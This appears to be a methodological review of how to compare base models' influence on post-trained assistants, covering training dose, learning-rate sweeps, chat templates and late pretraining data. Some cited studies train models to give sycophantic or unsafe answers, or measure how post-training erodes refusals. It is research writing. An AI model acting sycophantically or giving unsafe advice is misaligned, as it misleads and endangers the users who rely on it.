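$$T(d)=80\left(1-e^{-d}\right)$$

The trait score starts at 0 and levels off at 80 as the training dose increases. If a shared learning rate gives base model A a dose of 1 and base model B a dose of 0.5, A scores about 51 and B about 31. A researcher might well attribute the gap to pretraining text, even though the two models would score the same at equal doses.

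A shared rate can also hide a real difference. If the trait levels off at 60 in a third base model, C, and the shared rate gives C a dose of 2, C scores about 52, almost the same as A. At A's dose of 1, C would score only 38.

Retuning can also mislead, because capability often stops improving well before training stops changing a model's manner. If every dose between 1 and 2 gives nearly the same benchmark score, the choice among them depends on benchmark noise. If retuning results in a dose of 1 for A and 2 for B, their trait scores are 51 and 69, so B now looks like the base with more of the trait.

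### When sensitivity to training is a confound

One objection is that a model's sensitivity to training may come from pretraining, in which case correcting for it would remove part of the effect researchers want to measure. There is good evidence for the premise. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) pretrained models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens, then fine-tuned them at fixed learning rates. The longer the pretraining, the more the same fine-tuning damaged a model's predictions of ordinary web text. Adding random noise of a fixed size to the weights had a similar effect.

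Retuning didn't always solve this. Springer and colleagues also fine-tuned checkpoints of Ai2's OLMo-1B, choosing the best learning rate for each. After instruction tuning, the checkpoint with 3 trillion tokens of pretraining still did up to 3% worse on AlpacaEval than the one with 2.3 trillion. They did not see this decline in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo over the same range of pretraining, so it's hard to say how much the effect matters for larger models.

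Other pretraining settings also affect the results of fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) found that models pretrained with more weight decay, which continually shrinks the weights, gained more from fine-tuning at each of three learning rates. In *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), models whose learning rate stayed constant after warming up could score poorly after pretraining but best after SFT, even though the team searched for the best SFT learning rate for each model, from 0.0000005 to 0.001.

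Like the tokenizer, sensitivity is part of the whole-base effect but confounds the text effect, because differences in pretraining length or weight decay could produce the same gap as a corpus of warmer text.

The pretraining corpus might also affect how strongly a base model responds to SFT. Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025), in *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, found that base models improved more from training data they could already predict well. A corpus full of polite dialogue could therefore make a model respond more strongly to polite SFT data. Equalising the dose would remove this part of the corpus's effect, just as matching models on capability removes the part that works through knowledge.

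### How much the best learning rate varies

Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, fine-tuned six released models on the Tülu 3 SFT data. They chose each model's learning rate by loss on held-out data, where lower is better. Rates in the table are in units of 0.00001.

| Model | Rates tried | Best rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 4 |
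| Qwen3 4B | 1, 2, 4, 8 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 1, 2, 4 | 2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.5, 1, 2, 4 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 2, 5 | 2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1, 2, 5, 10 | 5 |

Within Qwen3, the best learning rate for the smallest model was four times the best rate for the largest. The best rate for Llama 2 was two and a half times that for the Qwen models closest to it in size. The best rate for Qwen2.5 was the lowest one tried, so its true optimum may be lower.

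The AI company Thinking Machines offers a rule of thumb. For full fine-tuning, the formula in Thinking Machines' *Supervised Learning Hyperparameters* is

$$\text{learning rate}=0.00005\times\left(\frac{2000}{H}\right)^{P}$$

where *H* is the width of the network and *P* is 0.0775 for Qwen models and 0.781 for Llama models. At a width of 4,096, this gives about 4.7 for Qwen and 2.9 for Llama in the table's units. Qwen now has the higher rate, the opposite of what Zhao and colleagues found. Different generations of Llama or different batch sizes could explain the disagreement, but a rate that suits one family is clearly a poor guess for another.

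Models pretrained on identical text can still have different best learning rates for SFT. Zhao and colleagues pretrained 1.2-billion-parameter models on the same data, varying only the optimizer, the algorithm that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Models pretrained with AdamW did best at an SFT learning rate of 0.0004, while those pretrained with Muon did best at 0.0008.

They also continued pretraining these models on the original kind of text. At one fixed learning rate, models had a lower loss when the optimizer matched the one used in the original pretraining, which looked like an interaction between the base model and the later training. The pattern disappeared once they tuned the learning rate for each combination of optimizers. *Learning Rate Matters* reports a similar result for LoRA variants, which all performed within 1–2% of each other after tuning.

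The best learning rate also depends on the test used to choose it. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) fine-tuned 21 base models on several tasks and selected a learning rate for each combination of model and task. Qwen3-8B-Base did best at 0.00001 on one task and at 0.0002 on another. A team that retunes by capability could therefore use learning rates that differ by a factor of 20 for the same base model, depending on the capability it measures.

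Harada and colleagues instead used the same settings for every base model in the largest of these studies, which had 1,070 training runs on twelve base models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They chose the settings by trying 96 combinations on six datasets with Llama 3 8B alone, scoring them on general knowledge and chat. They then mapped 757 fine-tuned models using the probabilities the models gave to evaluation text. The models clustered almost perfectly by base model and only weakly by training data.

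Light training may have contributed to that result. Most runs used only 1,000 examples, and the LoRA runs used a learning rate of 0.000002, a fifth of the rate used for full fine-tuning. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, which swept the learning rate in every condition to remove this confound, found that LoRA works best at about ten times the full fine-tuning rate. Lightly trained models stay close to their bases, so they would tend to cluster by base whatever data they were trained on. The evaluation text also came mostly from tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding, so the map provides little evidence about character.

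### Sweeps that measured traits

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) come closest to producing a curve of trait against dose. They trained five released assistants, including Qwen, Llama and OLMo models, on either unsafe or excessively sycophantic answers. Each run used examples from one subject, such as medicine or law. They varied the learning rate, weight decay, length of training and other settings, then counted how often each model showed the trait in that subject and in others.

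Let *p*<sub>in</sub> be the rate at which a model shows the trait in the training subject and *p*<sub>out</sub> the rate in another subject. For most pairs of subjects, the results from all five models fell close to a single line,

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx\alpha+\beta\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

where Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a rate into standard deviations on a normal curve. The trait rates themselves differed a lot between models. But changing the learning rate or the length of training mostly moved a model along the line, so a model that learned the trait less in medicine also showed it less elsewhere.

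This fits the example of A and B, in which one curve explains both scores. If Llama turns out more sycophantic than Qwen on general questions, the reason may be that it learned more sycophancy under the same settings. A line fitted to four of the models predicted the fifth model's sycophancy rates in other subjects well, with a median *R*² of 0.94 (1 would be perfect), but the figure for unsafe advice was only 0.67.

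OLMo 3 was one exception. After training on unsafe advice about extreme sports, its line for medical questions had a slope of 0.16, compared with 0.39 to 0.66 for the other models. If the rate of unsafe answers about sports rose by one standard deviation, from 50% to 84%, a slope of 0.5 would raise the rate on medical questions from 16% to 31%, while OLMo 3's slope would raise it only to 20%. Different doses can't easily explain this, because the comparison already allows for how much each model learned about sports.

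The trait rate in the training subject is an imperfect measure of dose, though. If pretraining made a model resistant to flattery, that resistance would lower the rate in both subjects, and the model's results would still fall on the common line. All five models had also been through their developers' post-training, so OLMo's unusual slope may not come from pretraining.

Too high a dose can also make a model incoherent. *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* (2026) measured traits in Qwen3-4B during repeated rounds of DPO with various learning rates and batch sizes. At the higher learning rates, traits grew stronger from round to round, but the models also became quite incoherent. A high trait score from such a model is weak evidence about the character of a usable assistant. Mukherjee and colleagues dealt with this by discarding any evaluation in which at least a quarter of the answers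 were degenerate.

*Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* used warmth itself to check that training was comparable across models. The team trained four open models at the same learning rate and saved each at eight points, from half an epoch to ten epochs. OpenAI doesn't reveal the learning rate behind its fine-tuning service, so for GPT-4o the team adjusted a multiplier and confirmed that warmth rose along a similar path. This was reasonable because the study was about the side effects of warmth. Researchers who wanted to know which base model becomes warmest couldn't match models this way, because matching would remove the difference they wanted to measure.

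### Comparing the remedies

An equal search budget gives every base the same number of trial runs, so that researchers don't tune one carefully and neglect another. Zhao and colleagues tried four learning rates for Llama 2 and two for Qwen2.5, though they also varied how the Qwen rate declined during training. The range of rates searched also matters. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* found that Qwen3 trained stably at rates of 0.00001 to 0.0001, while the older XGLM family needed 0.00005 to 0.001. The team adapted the range to each family and usually extended it when the best rate was at its edge. An equal budget makes the search fairer but doesn't make the training equally strong for every base.

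To avoid choosing the settings that produce the gap they expect, researchers can fix a selection rule that ignores character in advance and apply it before looking at any trait scores. Held-out loss doesn't fully meet this requirement, because if the held-out replies are warm, the model that imitates warmth best will tend to have the lowest loss. A mathematics score is more independent of warmth, but when several settings score about the same, the warmth of the one selected may be a matter of chance, as in the example where doses of 1 and 2 gave almost equal capability. The MMLU threshold that Itzhak and colleagues used has the same weakness. It is better to measure the trait at every setting that performs about as well as the best one and report the range.

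Matching on KL divergence addresses the dose directly. If π<sub>0</sub> is the model before post-training and π the model afterwards, one version is

$$D=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

*D* is the average drop in the log probability of the original model's responses *y* to prompts *x*. In reinforcement learning experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that KL divergence from the starting model tracked the loss of earlier abilities better than the learning rate or the total size of the weight changes did. At the same learning rate, AdamW generally produced more divergence than Muon. Researchers could train each base model at several learning rates and compare the versions with equal *D*, using the same prompts and dividing by the number of bytes if the tokenizers differ.

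The drawback is that *D* counts every change in a model's output. If a base has rarely seen a conversation, much of the allowed change goes to learning to answer and stop, which leaves less for learning a warm tone. A single number for dose also can't show where the weights changed, which Mukherjee and colleagues found can matter. When they trained only three late layers, unsafe behaviour generally spread less to other subjects than when they trained three early ones, even in models that had learned the behaviour equally well in the training subject.

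Another option is to match on held-out loss, training each base until it predicts the same unseen conversations equally well, again measured per byte. This equalises how closely the models fit the example replies, rather than how far they move from their starting points, as KL matching does. Loss matching therefore tends to remove differences in any trait those replies display, including differences that came from pretraining. It also gives less training to a base that could already predict such conversations well.

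Researchers can avoid choosing one point for the comparison by training each base at several learning rates and reporting the whole curve of trait score against measured dose. The scores of A and B would fall on one curve and those of C on a lower one. The single-rate comparison got both of these relationships wrong. If two curves cross, which base is warmer depends on the dose. Crossing is a real possibility, since Dhoot and colleagues' Qwen models learned caution early and their Gemma models learned it late.

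The main objection to sweeping learning rates is the compute required. Five learning rates and three seeds for each of two bases would take 30 training runs. Saving checkpoints during a single run takes less compute, but most recipes lower the learning rate towards the end, so a checkpoint from the middle may behave differently from a finished model with the same dose. Plotting the trait against both KL divergence and held-out loss would also show whether the conclusion depends on how dose is measured.

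Repeating the comparison at one other learning rate is a check that takes less compute. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026, *Similar Models Learn Differently*) did this with two versions of a small OLMo 2 model that differed only in the last stretch of pretraining text. During DPO, both versions became less likely to refuse harmful requests, one more than the other. Cutting the learning rate from 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> to 2 × 10<sup>−7</sup> made this decline smaller in both versions but preserved the gap between them.

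That makes the gap unlikely to be peculiar to one learning rate, but testing a second shared rate can't rule out a difference in dose. If researchers halved the doses of A and B to 0.5 and 0.25, the scores would be about 31 and 18, and the gap would remain even though the two bases respond identically to the same dose. The check is more persuasive in Lu and colleagues' study because their two versions shared almost all of their pretraining, which gave them less reason to differ in sensitivity. It would be much weaker evidence for a pair like Olmo Hybrid and Qwen3.5.

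## Switching the chat template on and off

The chat template around a message can change how an assistant behaves even though its weights stay the same. The template can also affect two base models differently if only one of them had learned the template's markers before the shared post-training.

### What the template adds to a message

Chat software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled with a role such as user or assistant. The chat template is a short program that joins the messages into one string with markers between them, and the tokenizer turns each marker into a single special token. To get a reply, the software adds the label that opens an assistant turn. The model then writes until it produces the end-of-turn token.

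The table describes what two models receive when a user writes "hello". The Qwen2.5 format comes from Qwen's documentation page *Key Concepts*, and the Llama 4 format from an example prompt in *Llms-Txt*, Unsloth's documentation for its fine-tuning tool.

| | Qwen2.5 | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| System turn | "You are Qwen, created by Alibaba Cloud. You are a helpful assistant." | none in the example |
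| Start of the user's turn | turn-start marker, the word "user", one line break | header-start marker, the word "user", header-end marker, two line breaks |
| Message | hello | hello |
| End of the user's turn | turn-end marker, one line break | end-of-turn marker |
| Opening for the reply | turn-start marker, the word "assistant", one line break | header-start marker, the word "assistant", header-end marker, two line breaks |

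The system turn holds instructions about how the model should behave, and it can directly assign a character. In an example from the Qwen3 edition of Qwen's *Key Concepts*, the system message is "You are a cat" and the assistant greets the user with a meow. If a developer leaves the system turn empty, Qwen2.5's template fills it with the default text in the table, which gives the model's name and maker and describes it as helpful before the user's first message. Qwen dropped this default from Qwen3 onwards. According to Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025), Qwen3 still identifies its maker correctly when asked, so the information is also in the weights.

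Suppose researchers fine-tune Qwen2.5 and Llama base models on the same conversations, each in its own family's template. Every Qwen example might open with a statement that the assistant is Qwen, while the Llama examples do not. If the Qwen-based assistant later describes itself differently from the Llama-based one, the cause may be two sentences in its template rather than the base model. Researchers can catch this by printing a few training examples exactly as each model receives them.

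Templates can also contain other settings. Hugging Face describes a switch in Qwen3's template that turns off step-by-step reasoning by inserting an empty reasoning block before the reply. Two assistants could differ in manner only because one reasons before answering.

### The same weights with and without a template

Maczan (2026), in *As a Language Model*, tested how much the chat template changes what models write about themselves. The experiment used eight pairs of base and post-trained models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The base models received ten prompts inviting self-description as plain text, and the post-trained models received the same prompts both as plain text and in their chat templates. Each model answered each prompt ten times per condition.

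A language-model judge checked each response for disclaimers, such as "As an AI, I don't have feelings", and experiential language, such as "I feel" or "I wonder". It also scored how strongly each response referred to the model that wrote it.

| | Disclaimers | Experiential language | Self-reference (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, plain text | 12% | 5.5% | 0.72 |
| Post-trained model, plain text | 36% | 15% | 1.27 |
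| Post-trained model, chat template | 53% | 1% | 1.90 |

In plain text, disclaimers rose from 12% in the base models to 36% in the post-trained models. This rise comes from post-training, since the format was the same. Adding the chat template raised the post-trained models' rate from 36% to 53%. The change of format caused this rise, since the weights were the same. All eight post-trained models gave more disclaimers and used less experiential language with the template than without it.

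The effect of post-training on experiential language depends on the prompt format. Post-training seems to have nearly eliminated this language when researchers test the assistants with the chat template, but nearly tripled it when they use plain text.

Maczan also looked for the effect inside three of the models. For each model, he subtracted the average activations when it wasn't disclaiming from the average when it was. Adding this difference to the activations during plain-text generation raised the disclaimer rate at least to the level seen with the template. In Gemma 2 9B, for example, the rate rose from 52% to 75%, the same as with the template. The evidence is weaker for Qwen 2.5 7B, where adding a random direction of the same size lowered the rate by 25 points for unknown reasons.

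Ten handwritten prompts are a small sample of the ways people ask a model about itself, and larger models may respond differently. These models learned to act as assistants inside their templates, and without one a model may treat a question as the start of a piece of writing. Gemma's plain-text answer about "a ceaseless river of data flowing through me", for example, reads more like a poem than a self-report. Plain text is therefore not a neutral way to see a model's real character. The default system text may also have contributed to the template's effect on the Qwen2.5 models.

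The design has no condition in which base models receive the template, so it can't show whether the markers affect a model before post-training, or whether they affect some base models more than others. Researchers need to know both to make a comparison across base models.

### Markers that only one base has learned

Meta's Llama 3 8B base model has the chat markers in its vocabulary. Daniel and Michael Han reported in *Finetune Llama 3* (2024) that these markers were among 287 tokens Meta had left untrained. Fine-tuning the model with the chat template could produce gradients that weren't valid numbers, which ruins the training. *Llama 3 8B fixed special embedding*, a repaired copy of the model, replaces the all-zero vectors of three chat markers with the average vector of the other tokens. This should make training possible, but the model still has to learn what the markers are for.

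Qwen3.5-9B-Base, by contrast, came with its chat markers already trained. Even generations of one family can differ in this, since Qwen says the Qwen3 base models have not learned the predefined template.

If researchers fine-tune Llama 3 8B and Qwen3.5-9B-Base on the same thousand conversations in one of these formats, one model has to learn that the markers introduce an assistant's reply. The other may already associate them with one, and may also have picked up some of the manner of the replies that followed them in pretraining. A long SFT stage would probably remove most of this difference, but a short one might not. The difference could also persist under LoRA, which by default leaves the token vectors frozen.

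Base models can also respond differently to a template written in ordinary words. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, gave base models 500 mathematics problems and counted how often they answered instead of continuing the text. One format, the R1 template, describes a conversation between a User and an Assistant who thinks before answering. The Llama and DeepSeek models answered more often with this template than with none. The Qwen2.5 models did best without a template, answering every time.

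The choice of template also had a large effect on accuracy. The table gives average scores on five mathematics tests, in per cent, for two Qwen base models before any post-training by Liu and colleagues:

| | R1 template | Qwen's chat template | No template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.9 | 24.2 | 33.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0 | 26.5 | 38.2 |

Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen pretrained these models on questions joined directly to their answers. If so, even Qwen's own template resembles the pretraining data less than a bare question does.

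Liu and colleagues then trained the smaller model with reinforcement learning. Given suitable training questions, it reached about 40% with every template, so the gain from training was about 32 points with the R1 template and only 7 with no template. Much of the larger gain came from undoing the damage the template had done. A study of character could similarly overstate how much post-training changed a base model if it tested the base model in an unsuitable format.

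Using different prompts for different models avoids some of these problems but makes the recipe less uniform. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trained ten base models by reinforcement learning with the same settings, but used simpler prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and the two smallest Qwen2.5 models, because complex prompts often made training unstable in models that were weak at following instructions. A difference between Llama 3.1 8B and the larger Qwen models could therefore come partly from the prompts.

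*Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (Wang, Dravid and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that late pretraining can attach a behaviour to an arbitrary string. "Okay" opened 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in Olmo 3's mid-training data. Making the 7-billion-parameter base model start its answers with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay" raised its score on a mathematics test from 42% to 78%. A version trained with reinforcement learning scored 75%.

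They then repeated a shortened mid-training run with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout the data. Making the model start with "Chicken" gave a score of 37.2%, compared with 2.4% after mid-training on the original data. A similar edit made "Think duck duck goose" work as an instruction to reason.

Starting with "Okay" and a comma also made the Olmo model refuse less and give more harmful answers. With a full stop and a blank line before "Okay", it was better at refusing harmful requests while answering harmless ones. Wang and colleagues didn't test role markers, but a role marker is also an arbitrary string that a model learns to associate with certain kinds of text. Even a difference between one line break and two could plausibly matter.

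### Training in one format and testing in another

The effect of the test format can also depend on the training format. Lyu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Keeping LLMs Aligned After Fine-tuning*, fine-tuned the released Llama 2 7B chat model on school mathematics problems and then sent it 400 harmful requests. They varied whether the template included Meta's recommended system prompt, which asks for helpful but safe answers. The table shows the percentage of requests that drew a reply with the highest harmfulness rating, averaged over three seeds for the fine-tuned models.

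| | Tested without the safety prompt | Tested with the safety prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| Fine-tuned without the safety prompt | 11.0 | 1.1 |
| Fine-tuned with the safety prompt | 6.8 | 18.1 |

Fine-tuning did the most damage when the test format matched the training format. One likely explanation is that the model learned to associate simply answering with the training format. Lyu and colleagues therefore recommend leaving the safety prompt out of fine-tuning and adding it afterwards.

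Evaluation software can confound a cross-base comparison if it automatically applies the chat template stored with each model. Researchers might train two bases in a shared format and unknowingly test each one in its developer's format. If one developer's format is closer to the training format than the other's, the results could differ even if the assistants would have behaved alike in the shared format.

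### Choosing a template for the comparison

A developer choosing a base model will probably use each model's native template, so comparing the models with their native templates is most relevant to that choice. This comparison is less suitable for isolating the effect of pretraining text, because the templates may differ in their markers, their default system text and how familiar the models are with them. Removing the default text would still leave any differences in markers and familiarity.

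Plain text with labels such as "User" and "Assistant" avoids special tokens, but a base model may already associate those labels with particular behavior. *Safety Pretraining* (2025), for example, describes turning harmful web pages into pretraining dialogues in which an Assistant declines a User's requests. A base model trained on such data could be more likely to refuse when a prompt contains those labels. Plain text also lacks a dedicated end-of-turn token, so a model may write the user's next message as well.

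A new template with markers that none of the base models has seen would make their starting points more equal. Researchers would add the markers to each vocabulary, set their initial vectors by the same rule and train those vectors along with the rest of the model. But this discards any preparation a developer has built into the native markers, so the results would be less useful for choosing a base model. A model with a lot of chat data in its pretraining might also recognise the alternating turns despite the new markers.

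For a question about pretraining text, the new template with no default system text seems the best choice for training. Researchers should then test every assistant both in that template and in plain text. Testing takes much less compute than training, so they can also run the same tests on the base models before post-training. Mixing the two formats at random in the training data would make both familiar at test time.

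If the gap between two assistants stays about the same in both formats, the markers are unlikely to be its main cause at test time. If the gap changes, there is an interaction between base and template:

$$I=(Y_{A,\text{template}}-Y_{B,\text{template}})-(Y_{A,\text{plain}}-Y_{B,\text{plain}})$$

where *Y* is the trait score of the assistant built on base A or B. Maczan's figures provide an example, although these models had different post-training. With their templates, Gemma 2 9B gave disclaimers in 75% of responses and Qwen 2.5 7B in 40%, a gap of 35 points. In plain text the rates were 52% and 28%, a gap of 24 points. The interaction is therefore 11 points. If each rate comes from 100 independent responses, the standard error of the interaction is about 9 points, so it could easily be noise.

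If the interaction is clear, researchers should report the gap in each format instead of a single average. The tests on the base models can help explain the interaction. If base A already responds like an assistant in the template and base B doesn't, A may have learned from similar conversations in pretraining, or from other instruction data, such as the Tülu 3 SFT data that Ettinger and colleagues included in Olmo 3's mid-training. In that case, the gap would be weak evidence about the effect of the rest of A's corpus. If the two base models respond alike, the interaction probably arose during post-training, perhaps because one model came to associate the trait more closely with the template's markers.

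## Instruction data and other late material already in the base model

Instruction data used to train a base model can shape the resulting assistant in ways that look like effects of ordinary pretraining text. Some developers disclose this data more fully than others, and its effects may not appear until the last stages of post-training.

### What developers disclose

Ai2 publishes its data in full. The OLMo 2 mid-training pool contains 17.0 billion tokens of Flan, the task collection behind Flan-T5, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). *OLMoTrace* (2025) counts 1.6 billion tokens in the entire post-training data of the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2. Ai2 sampled from the pool, so the models may not have been trained on all of the Flan data, but they were clearly trained on instruction-style text well before post-training.

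Ettinger and colleagues put 1.1 billion tokens of Tülu 3's SFT data (1.45 million documents) into Olmo 3's mid-training mix, including some documents that Ai2 had filtered out of the released Tülu 3 set. They separated the messages with blank lines because, in a trial with chat markers, the base model wrote the markers in its answers. If a researcher fine-tunes Olmo 3 and Llama 3.1 on the Tülu 3 data, Olmo 3 has already trained on most of it. Llama 3.1 is older than Tülu 3, so it can't have trained on the finished dataset, though it may have trained on some of the sources.

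Other developers' assistants wrote much of the remaining synthetic text in Olmo 3's training mix. GPT-4o mini turned Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5 32B Instruct wrote questions about Wikipedia passages, and several models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini, generated worked reasoning. The Olmo 3 base model was therefore trained on billions of tokens of other assistants' writing before post-training began.

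Qwen discloses the kinds of data it used but not the proportions. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes using Qwen2.5 models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and answers, instructions and code for pretraining. If instructions made up only 1% of two trillion such tokens, Qwen3 would have trained on 20 billion instruction tokens, over three times the 6.1 billion in Olmo 3's mid-training. The true figure could be much higher or lower. The *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024) specifies that two post-trained Qwen assistants wrote mathematical material for the base models. Some of the assistants' manner could therefore have passed into those models.

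Still less is known about Llama. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026) note in *Puro-2B* that the developers of Qwen, Gemma and Llama generally don't release their exact pretraining data or its order. Outsiders therefore have to infer what a model was trained on from its behaviour. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B was given the first 60% of each problem in MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, and correctly reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of them. Llama 3.1 8B did so for 3.8%. This is strong evidence that Qwen had trained on those problems, but the method only works for texts the tester already has, so it can't detect a developer's private instruction data.

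Chatbot text also reaches base models through ordinary web pages. Ettinger and colleagues kept chat data out of Olmo 3's main pretraining stage, but the web pages they used run to the end of 2024, two years after ChatGPT appeared, and presumably include many of its answers. Their quality filter scored pages by their resemblance to a set of good examples, which included chatbot conversations from UltraChat and WildChat, and they repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times. This probably favoured pages that read like an assistant's reply, even when a person wrote them.

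Lu and colleagues searched samples of 4,000 documents for phrases typical of an assistant's refusal and found a fair number in DCLM, a filtered web corpus. A keyword search can't distinguish a chatbot's "I'm sorry" from a person's, so the share of chatbot text in such corpora remains a guess.

### Six copies of one model

Lu and colleagues tested the effect of late material directly. They trained six copies of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, which had already trained on 49 billion tokens, on 500 million more tokens each, with a different source for each copy. The sources were educational web pages, DCLM, writing about norms and AI conduct, safety text, mathematical web pages and synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft answers, and critiques or revisions of those drafts.

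All six copies then went through the same SFT on 100,000 examples, some of which taught refusal, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. Lu and colleagues ran this post-training with three seeds. They counted an answer as a refusal if one of ten set phrases appeared near its start, and this method matched a trained classifier on 97–99% of answers.

After SFT, the copy with extra web pages refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the copy with safety text refused 88.2%. The two were also within about a point of each other on general capability and instruction-following. DPO then lowered both copies' refusal rates, but the web copy's fell more. The table shows the drops in percentage points on three sets of harmful requests, excluding prompts that overlapped with the safety text.

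| Test | Web copy | Safety copy |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

The finished web copy refused about 57% of the requests and the safety copy about 64%. SFT had taught both copies to refuse about equally, and the safety text affected how much of that tendency remained after DPO. Someone who tested the models only after SFT would have found no benefit from the safety text, while someone who tested only the finished models would have concluded that it made the model more inclined to refuse.

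The content of the extra text mattered, though it's not clear which feature was responsible. DCLM and the mathematical pages gave no protection. The writing about norms gave almost none overall, although it contained more explicit refusals than the safety text, so the model was probably not just copying refusal phrases. The synthetic educational text gave partial protection, which safety reasoning alone would not have predicted. After DPO, the refusal rate of the copy trained on it was not significantly different from the safety copy's (p = 0.59). Lu and colleagues also ran the recipe on the original model with no extra text, and its refusal rate fell the most, by 37.8 points, compared with 32.2 for the web copy.

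The timing of the safety text also mattered. Two more copies were trained on both DCLM and the safety text, in opposite orders. DPO removed an average of 21 points of refusal when the safety text came last and 36 when it came first. Both copies were trained on the same documents, so total exposure can't explain the difference.

The result also held under other kinds of post-training. Lu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach the web and safety copies to find greatest common divisors. Both reached about 59% accuracy, but the web copy lost 16.9 points of refusal and the safety copy lost 6.1. On a second arithmetic task, the losses were 18.2 and 10.5. DPO on human votes from Chatbot Arena, a much smaller dataset, lowered refusal by 9.1 points in the web copy and 6.8 in the safety copy. With Pythia-1B in place of OLMo 2, DPO lowered refusal by 25.3 points in the web copy and 10.5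 in the safety copy, although there the safety copy started about 5 points lower.

A difference in training dose is unlikely to explain the difference in refusal loss. In a single-seed check, DPO changed the weights of the two OLMo copies by almost exactly the same relative amount. An approximate KL divergence was about 11% higher for the web copy, which seems too little to account for its one-third larger loss of refusal.

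The safety copy also refused more harmless requests that sound harmful, so the protection did not make it a better judge of what to refuse. It scored 0.9 points lower on average across four capability tests. Exploratory tests of sycophancy and values gave no stable result, so the evidence concerns only refusal.

### Whether this applies to large base models

The protection shrank when Lu and colleagues added the same 500 million tokens later in pretraining. On the full sets of prompts, it was 9.1 points for the model already trained on 49 billion tokens, 3.0 points at 504 billion and about 0.5 points at 4 trillion. The 3.0-point result had a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so the true effect could be zero. On the early model, 50 million tokens of safety text still gave clear protection, but 5 million gave almost none.

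Developers' own late stages are far larger than 500 million tokens, so this may not mean that late material hardly matters in models trained on trillions of tokens. The figures for SmolLM3, a small open model from Hugging Face, come from *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026).

| Late material | Tokens before it | Tokens in it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
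| Lu and colleagues, earliest test | 49 billion | 0.5 billion | 1.0% |
| Lu and colleagues, latest test | 4.0 trillion | 0.5 billion | 0.01% |
| Olmo 3 7B, all of mid-training | 5.9 trillion | 100 billion | 1.7% |
| Olmo 3 7B, instruction data only | 5.9 trillion | 6.1 billion | 0.1% |
| Qwen3, reasoning stage | 30 trillion | 5 trillion | 17% |
| SmolLM3, all later stages | 8 trillion | 3.2 trillion | 40% |

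Relative to earlier training, each of these late stages is larger than the one that produced the 9-point effect. Olmo 3's instruction data alone amounts to 0.1%, a proportion at which Lu and colleagues' results were mixed. Ai2 also trained Olmo 3 on 50 billion tokens of long documents after mid-training, which might weaken the effect of the instruction data much as DCLM weakened the effect of earlier safety text. Nobody knows how well results from 1-billion-parameter models carry over to models this large. Still, two large base models that look alike after SFT could respond quite differently to DPO if their developers ended pretraining with different material.

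Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, found a similar hidden difference when they mixed post-training data into pretraining. In one experiment, they post-trained 135-million-parameter models on text about music. Models that had been trained on some of this text during pretraining predicted such text about as well after post-training as models that hadn't. But after further fine-tuning on chemistry, the models with early exposure forgot less about music. Early exposure also helped when the post-training data was Flan.

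The study measured prediction loss rather than behaviour. If the same holds for style, Olmo 3 could keep the style of the Tülu 3 conversations through DPO better than a base model first trained on them in SFT. That would look like a trait of Olmo 3's pretraining, and in a sense it would be, but it would come from a billion tokens of assistant conversations.

Even the order of the late data can make a difference that remains after post-training. Luo and colleagues trained two versions of a 2-billion-parameter model on the same pool of late data, one in random order and the other with the higher-rated documents last. After identical SFT on Tülu 3 data, the second version followed instructions better. The versions also differed in learning-rate schedule and in whether the team averaged several checkpoints, so order may not be the only cause.

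### Which parts of a trait exist before post-training

Studies that follow a model through its checkpoints can show when a trait appears. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* covers 741 checkpoints from 30 training histories. In each trial, the model reads a short moral account and then a verdict that the researchers wrote in the assistant's name. The user then disagrees or makes a neutral remark, and the model gives a second verdict. Capitulation is the probability that the model reverses the verdict after disagreement minus the probability that it does so after a neutral remark.

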